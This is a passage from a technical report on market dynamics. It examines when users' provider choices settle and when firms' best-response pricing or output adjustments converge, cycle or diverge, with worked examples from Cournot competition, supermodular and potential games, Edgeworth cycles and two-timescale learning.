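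Fortetsanakis and Papadopouli try to capture loyalty in another way, by adding noise to users' choices, and they interpret more noise as users being "stickier" with their provider. But in their equations, a user who reconsiders is equally likely to choose a given provider whether or not she already subscribes to it. The noise weakens her response to prices and quality but gives her current provider no advantage, so it does not reproduce the effect of a switching cost.

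Several settled shares can also arise when subscribers benefit from one another. Ren and colleagues give a user's utility as αq − δx + φx^γ − p, where α is the user's valuation of quality, q is a fixed basic quality, x is the share of users who subscribe, and p is the price. Congestion is measured by δ, and the benefit of having other subscribers by φ and γ. Take q = 1, δ = 0.5, φ = 2, γ = 1 and p = 1.2. If α is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next share is 1.5x − 0.2, kept between 0 and 1. The settled shares are 0, 0.4 and 1, but the share stays at 0.4 only if it starts exactly there. It eventually falls to 0 if the service launches with 39% of users and rises to 1 if it launches with 41%.

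Ren and colleagues show that when γ is at least 1, users are guaranteed to settle if the highest density of valuations, multiplied by (φγ + δ)/q, is less than 1. In the example this product is 2.5, so the condition is not met. When γ is below 1, the first few subscribers bring most of the benefit, and Ren and colleagues have no such guarantee, though users in their simulations settled from several starting points when congestion was moderate.

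Luo, Gao and Huang (2016), in *An Integrated Spectrum and Information Market for Green Cognitive Communications*, build both effects into a market for unused television frequencies. A user can share channels for free, pay for information about which shared channels are best, or lease a private channel. Sharing causes congestion, but the information becomes more accurate as more people buy it. Let B, A and L be the quality of the free, informed and leased options, with B lowest and L highest, and let v(y) be the value of the information when a fraction y of users buy it. Luo and colleagues prove that users reach a single set of settled shares if

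(v′/v) × (L − B)/(L − A) ≤ 1/κ

at all shares. Here κ is the highest valuation, over all possible shares, of a user on the border between leasing and information or between information and the free service. It plays the role of K, except that it depends on prices.

The condition limits how quickly the information improves as users join, whereas Ren and colleagues limit how quickly quality deteriorates. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Luo and colleagues' simulations settle at many prices that violate it. Luo and colleagues suppose that users choose daily, prices change monthly and the two sellers renegotiate their agreement yearly. But they describe the steps of the user process as a "virtual" device for finding the settled shares, so the number of steps does not measure how many days users would take to settle.

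### Two operators with similar quality

With two operators, the entrant's next share is

F((p₁ − p₂)/(q₁ − g)) − F(p₂/g),

where g is its quality in the previous period. The first term is the border with the incumbent and the second is the border with having no subscription. (If the entrant charges at least as much per unit of quality as the incumbent, it gets nobody.) When the entrant becomes more crowded, it loses users at both borders. Adding the two losses gives the condition that Ren and colleagues first published in 2010:

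(−g′/g) × q₁/(q₁ − g) < 1/K at every share.

The extra factor, q₁/(q₁ − g), is always above 1, and it is large when the two services are almost equally good. A small loss of quality then strongly affects which service a user prefers.

The operators in Ren and colleagues' numerical example are almost equally good. The theorem does not apply to either technology in the example, because the left side of the theorem's condition exceeds the limit of 1. It reaches about 1.78 with the common technology and about 1.68 with the split technology. With the split technology, it is above 1 whenever the entrant's share is below 0.44, which includes the equilibrium share of 0.324. Ren and colleagues do not report this check. They show that users settle when the entrant is alone, and omit the results for two operators because they say convergence is similar.

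Users settle much more slowly when the entrant competes with an incumbent than when it is alone. The settling times below are this report's calculations, using Ren and colleagues' user rule and parameters. When the entrant is alone and charges 1.2, the price they simulate, each period multiplies a small gap from the settled level by −0.04, and two periods remove 99% of it. At the equilibrium prices with two operators, the multiplier is about −0.72, and removing 99% takes about 14 periods. Almost all of the difference comes from users switching between the two operators. If the entrant gains an extra 0.01 of all users, its quality falls by only 0.0009, but the quality gap between the operators is 0.083, so the drop sends 0.007 of all users to the incumbent.

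The table gives the same calculation for the prices in each round of the operators' best responses, starting from shares of zero.

| Round | Incumbent's settled share | Entrant's settled share | Multiplier of a small gap | Periods to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.493 | −0.45 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.248 | −0.88 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.381 | 0.362 | −0.65 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.307 | −0.75 | 16 |
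| 5 | 0.354 | 0.333 | −0.70 | 13 |
| Limit | 0.346 | 0.324 | −0.72 | 14 |

Users settle more slowly when prices are high and shares are low. At prices that would give each operator a tenth of the market, about 1.36 and 1.30, the multiplier is −1.30 and users would not settle. So when the theorem's condition fails, users can actually fail to settle, although the operators never set such prices on this path.

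Market shares can swing widely after a price change, as they do between rounds 1 and 2. Both operators raise their prices sharply, aiming for shares of 0.268 and 0.248. If every user reconsiders each period, the entrant's share drops from 0.493 to 0.080, rises to 0.431, and falls to 0.116. The incumbent's goes from 0.500 to 0.430, then 0.090, then 0.396. After ten periods, the entrant's share is still 0.06 too high.

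Users take 14 periods to settle at the equilibrium prices and 35 periods to settle in round 2. If they reconsider every three days, those periods last six weeks and fifteen weeks, which fits within the several months or years for which Ren and colleagues expect prices to last. If they reconsider weekly, settling takes about three months at the equilibrium prices and eight in round 2, so an operator that revised its price every six months would move before users had settled in round 2. With monthly plans, the figures are 14 months and almost three years. Users settle sooner if the operators take turns after the entrant arrives, because the operators avoid the low shares of round 2. Users then need between 9 and 15 periods to settle after each of the first four moves.

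These times assume that every user reconsiders in every period. If only half do, settling takes about seven periods at both the equilibrium and round 2 prices. The entrant's share no longer swings back and forth, and the incumbent's share is now the slowest to settle because half of any error in it remains after each period. If only a tenth of users reconsider, nine-tenths of the error remains after each period, and settling takes about 44 periods, or ten months if periods are weekly. Whether users settle faster than firms change prices therefore depends as much on how many users reconsider each period as on how often they could.

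## When do firms' best responses reach equilibrium, and when do they cycle or diverge?

Even if users always settle before a firm revises its choice, and every firm knows its own payoffs, the firms may never settle. In the earlier linear market, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms that keep responding to each other approach the equilibrium, where each produces 1/3. Four firms that respond at the same time end up alternating between producing nothing and producing so much that the price falls to zero. The outcome depends on how strongly and in which direction firms react to their rivals, and on whether they all move at once.

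### Reactions smaller than their cause

In the linear market, a firm cuts its output by 0.005 when its rival's output rises by 0.01, so its sensitivity to that rival is 1/2. A firm with several rivals has a total sensitivity equal to the sum of its sensitivities to each of them, ignoring signs. If no firm's total exceeds some number k below 1, simultaneous best responses converge to equilibrium from any starting point.

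To see why, compare two runs of the process and let d be the largest gap between any firm's choice in one run and its choice in the other. No rival's choice differs by more than d, so no firm's next choice can differ by more than kd. After another period the largest gap is at most k²d, and it keeps shrinking towards zero, which makes best responses a contraction. If the second run is the first one shifted by a period, the gap is the largest change in any firm's choice from one period to the next. These changes must therefore shrink too, and the choices settle. They must settle at an equilibrium, because otherwise some firm would still want to move. There can be only one equilibrium, because two runs that started at different equilibria would stay there, but the gap between them would have to shrink.

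Price competition between differentiated products often meets this condition. Suppose each of n firms sells 1 − p + sR, where p is its own price, R is the sum of its rivals' prices, and s measures how much its sales rise when a rival raises its price. With no production costs, its best price is (1 + sR)/2, and its total sensitivity is (n − 1)s/2. If all firms raised their prices equally, some customers would presumably stop buying, so (n − 1)s is below 1 and total sensitivity is below 1/2, however many firms there are. With two firms and s = 0.5, prices that start at zero go to 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664, and approach 0.667.

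Convergence is harder to guarantee when firms compete on quantity and sell identical products. A unit of output from any rival lowers the common price by the same amount, so each rival adds 1/2 to a firm's total sensitivity. With n firms, the total is (n − 1)/2, which is below 1 only when there are two firms.

### Reactions in the same direction

In the differentiated market, when one firm raises its price, the others also want to raise theirs, regardless of how strongly they react. Economists call a game supermodular if a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. When each player chooses a single number and payoffs are smooth, a game is supermodular exactly when a rise in any rival's action never lowers a player's marginal payoff. In the example above, each unit increase in a rival's price raises a firm's marginal profit by s.

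Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, worked out what this implies for players who adjust to each other. Suppose every firm starts at the lowest price it could charge. Its first response can't be lower. Each firm then faces prices at least as high as before, so its next response is at least as high too, and the same holds in every later period. Because prices never fall and can't exceed some maximum, they converge to an equilibrium. It is the lowest equilibrium, because when all prices are at or below their levels in any given equilibrium, the firms' responses are too.

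Prices that start at the top fall in the same way to the highest equilibrium. A path from any other starting point stays between these two paths, so if the game has only one equilibrium, every path converges to it.

This proof uses only the ordering of the choices, so it doesn't require reactions to be small or best responses to change smoothly. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) attributes the theory's wide use in economics to its reliance on order and monotonicity instead of the convexity that older methods needed.

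Milgrom and Roberts show that the same limits hold for a much larger class of rules, including fictitious play and Bayesian learning. A rule belongs to the class if players eventually make only choices that they could justify by something in the range of their rivals' recent play. In a supermodular game with a single equilibrium, it therefore makes little difference whether firms move together, in turn or at irregular intervals, as long as all of them keep revising.

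Some standard models of price competition pass the test only after the logarithm of profit replaces profit. This leaves best responses unchanged because the price with the highest profit also has the highest log-profit. With constant unit costs, a model passes this way if a firm's customers become no more price-sensitive, in percentage terms, when its rivals raise their prices. The logit model, a common formula for how buyers divide among brands, has this property. Milgrom and Roberts prove that price competition with logit or linear demand has a single equilibrium, so adjusting firms reach it from any starting prices.

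If there are several equilibria, firms can still cycle between the lowest and the highest. Suppose two manufacturers each want to adopt a new interface standard only if the other does. Both adopting it is an equilibrium, and so is neither adopting it. If only one has adopted it at the start and both respond at the same time, they swap positions every period forever. If they take turns, the first to move copies the other and the process stops.

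### Reversing one firm's scale

Quantity competition fails the supermodularity test because a rival's extra output makes a firm's own output less attractive. With two firms, the game passes the test if firm 2's choice is described by its restraint, 1 − q₂, instead of its output, an approach Milgrom and Roberts credit to the economist Xavier Vives. When firm 2 shows more restraint, the price rises and firm 1 wants to produce more. When firm 1 produces more, the price falls and firm 2 wants to show more restraint. A higher action by either firm now makes a higher action more attractive to the other, although the market is unchanged.

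The lowest actions are an output of 0 for firm 1 and an output of 1, meaning no restraint, for firm 2. If the firms then respond simultaneously, firm 1's output goes through 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3125, while firm 2's goes through 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. Firm 1's output never falls, firm 2's never rises, and both approach 1/3. Relabelling firm 2's output as restraint works for any continuous costs and any demand function under which extra output by one firm lowers the other's marginal revenue. But curved demand can produce several equilibria, in which case the best one for firm 1 is the worst for firm 2.

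The trick fails with three firms. Each firm wants to cut its output when another expands, so every pair of firms needs scales that run in opposite directions. But a scale can run in only two directions, so at least two of the three firms must share one.

### Four firms that respond at once

Theocharis showed in 1960 that the number of firms alone can determine whether Cournot's process reaches equilibrium. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz note that Palander had published a more general version of this result in Swedish in 1939 (*The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*).

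With n identical firms, linear demand and no costs, the best response to a total rival output of R is (1 − R)/2, and each firm's equilibrium output is 1/(n + 1). Suppose every firm produces d too much. Each then faces rivals whose total is (n − 1)d too high, and responds with an output that is (n − 1)d/2 too low. Each period therefore multiplies the common error by −(n − 1)/2. (A constant unit cost, equal for all firms, changes the equilibrium but not this multiplier.)

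The multiplier is −1/2 for two firms, as in Cournot's duopoly, so the error shrinks. For three firms it is −1, so total output overshoots equilibrium by as much as it missed before, and keeps alternating forever. For four it is −3/2, and the error grows. Any differences between the firms' outputs halve in each period, so the firms become more alike even when their total output swings more widely.

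In equilibrium, four firms in the linear market each produce 0.2 and earn 0.04. In the table, each firm starts at an output of 0.25. As in the earlier table for two firms, expected profit is what each firm would earn if its rivals kept their outputs unchanged.

| Period | Output of each firm | Price | Profit expected | Profit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
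| 2 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.875 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The swings stop growing only because output can't be negative. From period 5 onwards, all four firms shut down in one period and each produce the monopoly output in the next, believing the others will stay shut. No firm earns anything in either period. Milgrom and Roberts objected to this kind of "cyclic behavior that the players somehow fail to notice".

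Palander and Theocharis did not follow the process this far, since both studied only small departures from equilibrium. Cánovas and colleagues prove that five or more firms with equal costs always end up in the two-period cycle unless total output starts at exactly its equilibrium level. In that case, each firm's distance from its equilibrium output halves every period, so the firms converge.

Differences in cost can end the cycle by driving firms out. Cánovas and colleagues give an example in which three firms have a unit cost of 0.8 and a fourth has a cost of 0.2. Starting from zero output, the fourth firm ends up alone, producing 0.4, and the others stay out because the price of 0.6 doesn't cover their costs. If the three firms have costs of 0.5 instead, the market never settles, and they alternate between 0 and 0.2 each while the fourth alternates between 0.1 and 0.4.

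The threshold of three firms depends on constant unit costs. Under Palander's condition, small errors die out when n − 1 times the slope of a firm's best response, ignoring its sign, is below 1. Unit costs that rise with output make best responses flatter. If producing q costs cq²/2, the best response becomes (1 − R)/(2 + c), and four firms converge whenever c is above 1.

### Moving part of the way

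The threshold also depends on how firms adjust. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) report that McManus and Quandt raised this objection to Theocharis's result in 1961, a year after it was published.

Partial adjustment steadies firms in the same way as users. If full responses multiply an error by −s, moving only a fraction ε of the way multiplies it by 1 − ε(1 + s). For the common error of n firms, s is (n − 1)/2, so the multiplier becomes

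1 − ε(n + 1)/2.

The error shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1, which requires ε to be below 4/(n + 1). The limit is 0.8 for four firms and about 0.36 for ten. If the four firms in the table move halfway to their best responses each period, each firm's output goes from 0.25 to 0.1875, then 0.2031, then 0.1992, which is within 0.001 of equilibrium.

If each firm moved a fraction ε = 2/(n + 1) of the way to its best response, the common error would disappear in one period. But partial adjustment removes differences between firms more slowly, multiplying them by 1 − ε/2 each period instead of halving them. Four firms that moved 40% of the way would correct their total output at once but take many periods to even out their shares.

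A market can also become stable if only some firms respond to their rivals' latest outputs. If one of the four firms always produces 0.2, the other three multiply a common error by −1, just as they would in a three-firm market. If two firms always produce 0.2, the multiplier is −1/2 and the market settles. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies such mixtures, including ones whose proportions change over time, and recovers Theocharis's threshold as a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make the market stable under a wider range of conditions. Theocharis's instability is therefore strongest when all firms make the same error at the same time.

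### Taking turns

Firms that move one at a time can converge even when each moves all the way to its best response. Suppose the four firms each start with an output of 0.25. The first cuts its output to 0.125. The second now faces less competition and cuts only to 0.188, the third cuts to 0.219 and the fourth to 0.234. After three rounds, their outputs are 0.199, 0.191, 0.196 and 0.207. Each firm takes into account the cuts its rivals have already made, so the firms don't all correct the same excess output.

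To show that this works for any number of firms, it helps to find a single quantity that rises with every move. In the linear market, it is

P = (sum of all outputs) − (sum of their squares) − (sum of the products of each pair).

If any one firm changes its output while the others keep theirs fixed, P changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. A function with this property is called a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. Monderer and Shapley developed the general theory in 1996.

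At 0.25 each, P is 0.375. When the first firm moves to 0.125, its profit rises from 0 to 0.0156, and P rises by the same amount to 0.3906. P can never exceed 0.4, its value at the equilibrium of 0.2 each. If firms keep taking turns, their gains must therefore shrink toward zero, which can happen only where no firm can gain by moving. In a game with finitely many choices, a process in which every move raises P must stop, because it can never return to an earlier position.

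The proof fails if firms move at the same time. Each of the four firms expects to gain 0.0156 by cutting its output from 0.25 to 0.125, because it assumes the other three will stay at 0.25. When all four cut at once, P falls from 0.375 to 0.344.

The potential also explains why partial adjustment helps. In the linear market, the distance from a firm's output to its best response is half its marginal profit, and its marginal profit equals the slope of P in that firm's direction. So when all firms move part of the way to their best responses, they climb P by the steepest route, and they overshoot the top only if their steps are too long.

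Yildiz (2024) shows in *Potential Games* that quantity competition has an exact potential of this kind only if demand is linear. Such a potential requires firm 2's output to affect firm 1's marginal profit by the same amount as firm 1's output affects firm 2's marginal profit. When demand is curved, each effect also depends on the output of the firm whose profit is affected, so the two effects differ whenever the firms produce different amounts.

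With many curved demand functions, firms that best-respond one at a time still move towards an equilibrium in Kukushkin's (2005) sense, although firms that respond simultaneously may not. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* replaces the exact potential with a weaker ordering that rises whenever one player switches to a best response that increases its payoff. This applies to quantity competition if each firm's profit depends on its rivals only through their total output, and if each firm always wants to produce less when that total rises.

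Firms can end up moving one at a time without agreeing on an order. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) give each firm a fixed chance of being able to change its output in any period, so sooner or later there is a run of periods in which only one firm moves at a time. They note that some inertia of this kind is needed to rule out certain cycles. Firms in their model can also switch from best responses to imitating whichever firm earned the most, which tends to push output up to the level at which firms act as if they could not affect the price. When firms make mistakes in choosing a rule less often than in choosing an output, almost all of the time either every firm best-responds at the Nash equilibrium or every firm imitates at the more competitive output.

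Firms that take turns responding to each other can reach equilibrium very quickly when customers' choices divide the market neatly. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz (2014), in *A Mirage of Market Allocation*, model internet providers that choose a latency, the delay before data arrives. Each customer picks the provider with the fewest subscribers among those within their delay limit, because it offers the most bandwidth per person. A provider first wants as many subscribers as possible, then the longest delay that keeps them, because slow networks cost less to build.

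Customers' choices can settle in more than one way, but each provider gets the same number of subscribers in every case, so its best response is well defined. Suppose customers' limits on delay are spread evenly from 20 to 100 milliseconds, and two equally large providers both start with a delay of 100. The first cuts its delay to 20 and captures almost the whole market. The second can win back at most half, by cutting its delay to 60. Neither then has a reason to change its delay. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz prove that providers that take turns always reach an equilibrium in a small number of rounds. The providers divide the market by customers' patience as if they had agreed to, although each has only responded to the other.

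### Undercutting

Price competition converges easily when products differ enough, but firms react abruptly when products are identical. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, everyone buys from the cheaper one, and total demand at price p is 1 − p. Against a rival that charges more than 0.5, the best response is the monopoly price, 0.5. Against a lower price, a firm wants to undercut its rival by as little as possible. If prices can take any value, a smaller cut always earns slightly more, so no best response exists.

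Rounding prices restores a best response. If prices have to be multiples of 0.01 and one firm starts at 0.50, the other charges 0.49, the first goes to 0.48, and so on down to 0.01. Another cut would bring the price to zero, so the next firm matches 0.01 and both stop. This takes 50 moves, and with price steps of 0.001 it would take 500. The firms reach almost the same outcome as in Bertrand's model, in which competition removes all profit, but their speed depends on the size of the price step, which economic models usually ignore.

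With limited capacity, the undercutting never ends. Suppose neither firm can produce more than 0.4, and the buyers who value the product most go to the cheaper firm first. The higher-priced firm can still sell 0.6 − p to the remaining buyers. Its best price is 0.30, which earns 0.09 whatever the cheaper firm charges. Undercutting earns 0.4 times the new price, which is more than 0.09 as long as that price is at least 0.23. Once undercutting would require a lower price, a firm does better by returning to 0.30, and its rival then starts undercutting again.

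Starting from 0.30, the firms therefore undercut each other in steps of 0.01 until one charges 0.23. Its rival could earn 0.088 by going to 0.22, but does better by returning to 0.30. The first firm then charges 0.29 and the decline starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who analysed price competition between firms with limited capacity. The firms have no equilibrium in fixed prices, so neither partial adjustment nor a different order of moves could lead them to one.

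If each firm could produce only 1/3, both would sell everything they can make at a price of 1/3, and neither would want to change its price. This is the Cournot outcome. Kreps and Scheinkman prove, under mild assumptions about demand, that it is the only equilibrium outcome when firms first choose how much to produce and then compete on price. This is a reason to model competition in quantities even where firms post prices, provided that production or capacity is harder to change than prices.

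It doesn't show that firms would get there by responding to each other's capacities. Suppose the firms take turns choosing capacities and have reached 0.5 and 0.25. At a price of 0.25 both would sell everything, but the larger firm would rather charge 0.375 and leave some capacity idle, earning 0.141 instead of 0.125. Its rival would then raise its own price, and the undercutting would begin again. Prices, the faster decision, therefore don't settle at these capacities. The argument from different decision speeds uses only what firms earn after faster decisions have settled, so it can't be applied as it stands.

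### Goods that people use together

Cournot also studied sellers whose products are useless without each other, such as the zinc and copper that go into brass. Buyers care only about the sum of the two prices. If demand is 1 minus that sum, each seller's best price is (1 − p)/2, where p is the other seller's price. Firms in the two-firm market choose their outputs by the same rule, so both prices approach 1/3, and the error halves at each step.

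The shape of demand matters a great deal to whether firms' best responses reach equilibrium. *Selling Complementary Goods* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan, 2017) considers demand that rises in steps, because buyers have only a few different limits on what they will pay. In one of its examples, with convenient numbers, buyers want 1 unit if the prices of the two goods add up to 1, and about 1.02 units if they add up to 0.99 or less.

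Both prices start at zero. Seller A responds first and charges 0.99, then seller B charges 0.01, which brings the total to 1. A cuts its price to 0.98, because a 1% lower price increases its sales by 2%. B raises its price to 0.02, because doubling its price reduces its sales by only 2%. A then cuts to 0.97, B raises its price to 0.03, and they continue until both charge about 0.5, after roughly 50 moves each.

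If the gap between the buyers' two limits were 0.001 instead of 0.01, with the difference in demand reduced to match, the process would take about 500 moves by each seller. There is no upper limit on how long it can take. Each seller responds to the other's price change with an equal and opposite change, so the errors don't shrink from one round to the next as they do with smooth demand. A guarantee of eventual convergence would be of no use here to operators that revise their prices once a year.

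The sellers may also settle at a bad equilibrium. Suppose one buyer would pay up to 2 for a pair of goods and 99 others would pay up to 1. If both prices start at zero, A raises its price to 1, and all 100 buyers would still buy. Any positive price from B would then lose the 99 buyers, so B's best response is to charge the remaining buyer 1. Neither seller can now gain by changing its price, and together they earn 2. Charging 0.5 each is also an equilibrium, and they would earn 100 together.

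Babaioff and colleagues construct other markets in which best responses from randomly chosen starting prices almost always lead to the worst equilibrium. They prove that the best-response process always stops when buyers have only two different limits, but they could not determine whether it always stops or can loop forever when buyers have three.

### No rule that works in every game

Best responses fail to reach equilibrium in some markets, and many other rules have a similar limitation. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, uncoupled process leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their theorem doesn't assume that players seek their best response, or even that they try to improve their payoffs.

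One of their proofs uses a game with three players who each have two options. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each option with probability 1/2.

Now suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 is worth a little more than the other. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first option with probability, say, 0.51, which keeps player 3 indifferent. Players 2 and 3 stay at 0.5. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest at 0.51 in the changed game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule can't depend on player 3's, so it must also leave player 1 at rest at 0.51 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.

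So when the other two players are at 0.5, player 1 doesn't correct its own small errors, and by the same reasoning neither do the others. Near an equilibrium, small errors combine into patterns that each grow or shrink at a certain rate. The sum of these rates equals the sum of the players' direct responses to their own errors, which is zero here. Stability in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense requires every rate to be negative (or to have a negative real part, if the pattern also oscillates), which is impossible when the rates sum to zero.

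Hart and Mas-Colell prove the same result for a game without randomization, which is closer to market competition because firms rarely choose outputs at random. Two players each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best response is a point in the same direction as the other's, but twice as far from the centre. The centre is the only equilibrium, and no smooth uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach equilibrium both in this game and in all slightly different ones.

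The theorem is compatible with best responses converging in some markets, because it only rules out an uncoupled rule that converges in all games. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which uncoupled rules succeed, including two-player potential games. They observe that players who know their game belongs to such a family also know something about each other's payoffs. In the linear market, for example, all firms sell at one price, so a firm knows that its output affects a rival's marginal profit exactly as the rival's output affects its own marginal profit. The assumptions that make best responses converge therefore supply some of the information about rivals that the rule leaves out.

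Players can reach equilibrium in more cases if they remember more and sometimes act at random. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment and recall only the last two periods can almost surely reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, where one exists. For example, each player could repeat its choice if nobody has changed theirs and it is already playing a best response, and otherwise choose at random. This is more like searching than adjusting, and it can take extremely long. If four firms have 100 possible outputs each and there is one equilibrium, a random draw by all four has a 1 in 100 million chance of finding it.

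More recently, Toonsi and Shamma studied what memory can achieve without random search. Their *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, lets each player keep additional information, such as a forecast built from past payoffs. They prove that for any isolated equilibrium in which players give every option some probability, some uncoupled rule of this kind leads players there if they start nearby. An earlier rule based on anticipation had already reached the equilibrium of the three-player game. But Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can reach the equilibria of both, so uncoupled players would need to know which game they were in before they chose how to learn.

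*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies which equilibria players can reach through gradual adjustment. The players move in small steps towards a smoothed best response, which favours better options without always choosing the best one. If an equilibrium in randomized choices passes a stability test that applies to a whole family of adjustment rules, these players can get as close to it as they like by taking small enough steps. Such an equilibrium is also efficient in a limited sense. No joint change near the equilibrium would make every player better off, leaving aside the parts of each player's payoff that its own choice can't affect.

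So and Ma contrast this with strict equilibria, where each player has a single best choice. Players find strict equilibria more easily, but can settle at one that is bad for all of them. Similarly, the two firms in the linear market converge to 1/3 each, although both would earn more at 1/4.

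## How much faster than firms must users be?

A firm may review its price while some users are still deciding whether to stay. Mathematicians have worked out when it is safe to treat the faster of two processes that respond to each other, here the users' decisions, as settled. How much faster users must be than firms varies widely with the rule firms follow in setting prices.

Economists used this idea before they had the mathematics for it. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) explains the price of fish over three horizons. From day to day, the price depends on the catch. Over a year or two, higher demand draws more work out of existing boats and crews, and over a generation it changes how many boats and crews there are. At each horizon, Marshall treats the slower changes as not yet begun and the faster ones as complete.

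In 1961, Herbert Simon and Albert Ando analyzed linear systems whose variables fall into groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. Each group first settles almost as if it were alone, and then the groups slowly adjust to each other. In their example, heat spreads quickly within each room of a building and slowly through the walls between rooms.

### Hold the price still, then let it move

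Suppose a single firm would have a settled share of 1 − p at price p. Its actual share, x, moves towards that level over time. As in the midpoint rule from the linear market, the firm keeps moving its price towards (p + x)/2, which is the best price if users have settled. In continuous time, the two rules are

dp/dt = (x − p)/2

r dx/dt = 1 − p − x

where r is the speed of the price relative to the speed of users. A small r means that users are fast.

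If p is held fixed, x settles at 1 − p from any starting share. Substituting this into the price rule gives dp/dt = 0.5 − p, which depends only on the price, so the price converges to 0.5. This method is called singular perturbation, because setting r to zero turns the second equation from a rule of motion into a fixed relationship, x = 1 − p, called the slow manifold. The users' process at a fixed price is the boundary-layer system, and the remaining price equation is the reduced system.

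Users must settle at every fixed price, and the price must settle if users adjust to it instantly. Under these and some technical conditions, there is a threshold, r*, and the combined process settles whenever r, the firm's speed relative to users', is below it. This is because fast users never fall far behind the price. If a tenth of users reconsider in each period and the price rises by 0.01 per period, the share stays about 0.1 above the level where it would settle at the current price. If half reconsider, it stays only 0.02 above.

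The firm's rule above works at any r. The price oscillates on its way to 0.5 unless users close their gap at least 2.9 times as fast as the price closes its own (or are extremely slow), but it always gets there. Now suppose the firm follows a more contrived rule:

dp/dt = (p − 0.5) + 2(x − 0.5)

At any given share, this firm pushes its price further from 0.5 and relies on users' reactions to bring it back. If users settle instantly, the rule reduces to dp/dt = 0.5 − p, as before. But the combined process now settles only if r is below 1, and if r is above 1, the swings grow. The reduced equation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how much faster users need to be.

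Fast users also can't stabilize a price process that is already unstable. When four firms in the linear market respond to each other simultaneously, their prices never settle, even though buyers react instantly.

### Users and prices in one analysis

*An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (Alpcan, Pavel and Stefanovic, 2010) applies this method to communication networks. Each user chooses an action, such as how much power to transmit with, and gradually changes it to lower her own costs. Users also interfere with each other. A designer charges each user a price and adjusts it in the direction that would raise the users' total utility after they settle, rather than to raise revenue as a firm might.

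Alpcan and colleagues first assume that users have already settled. Prices then reach the best outcome if every small change in prices affects what users settle on. When users and prices move together, this also requires, roughly, that each user's pull towards her own best choice outweighs the disturbance from other users.

The proof combines two measures of how far the system is from rest. The first is the shortfall in total utility, which shrinks as prices adjust if users have settled. The second is how far users are from settling, which shrinks if prices are fixed. When prices and users' choices both change, each process disturbs the other, but the users' measure shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/r. If r is small enough, this outweighs the disturbances, and a weighted sum of the two measures always falls.

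So r only has to be below some positive r*, whose value the theorem does not give. Alpcan and colleagues state the theorem for any starting point, but their proof shows only that the equilibrium is stable, which covers only nearby starting points. They simulate two users of an optical fibre link who adjust 100 times for each change in prices. Prices start at a quarter of their equilibrium values and converge within 50 changes. A ratio of 100 to 1 is enough in this example, but they tried no other ratio, so it may be far more than necessary.

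The condition that prices must affect users' choices can fail in simple markets. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two roads on which delay equals traffic. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, every driver takes the cheaper road, and a small change in either toll does not change any driver's choice. An authority that adjusts tolls based on the effect of small changes then stops adjusting them, although equal tolls would halve the total delay. A firm whose price is far too high to attract any users has the same problem, no matter how quickly users react.

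### A ratio that tends to zero

Firms change their prices in steps and observe demand with random noise, a setting covered by the theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation. In period k, the fast variable moves a fraction γₖ of the way to its target and the slow variable moves a fraction βₖ. Both fractions shrink over time, but each must sum to infinity over all periods so that the variables can move as far as they need to. Their squares must have a finite sum so that random errors average out. The ratio βₖ/γₖ must also tend to zero. With γₖ = k^−0.6 and βₖ = 1/k, for example, the slow variable moves 16% as fast as the fast one in period 100 and 2.5% as fast in period 10,000.

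In Maheshwari and colleagues' main model, players keep updating their strategies while an operator slowly adjusts a charge on each of them. The operator moves each player's charge towards that player's externality, which is the extra cost to everyone else when the player does slightly more. If strategies and charges both stop changing, the players' Nash equilibrium is also the best outcome for society.

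The convergence proof has two stages. In the first, charges change at βₖ/γₖ times the speed of strategies. This ratio tends to zero, so strategies eventually behave as if charges were fixed. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that for any fixed charges, strategies reach a single equilibrium from every starting point. Best responses satisfy this assumption in potential games, among others. In the second stage, strategies are always close to equilibrium, so charges follow nearly the same path as if players reached equilibrium instantly. The proof must then show that this path leads to the right charges and that nothing grows without limit.

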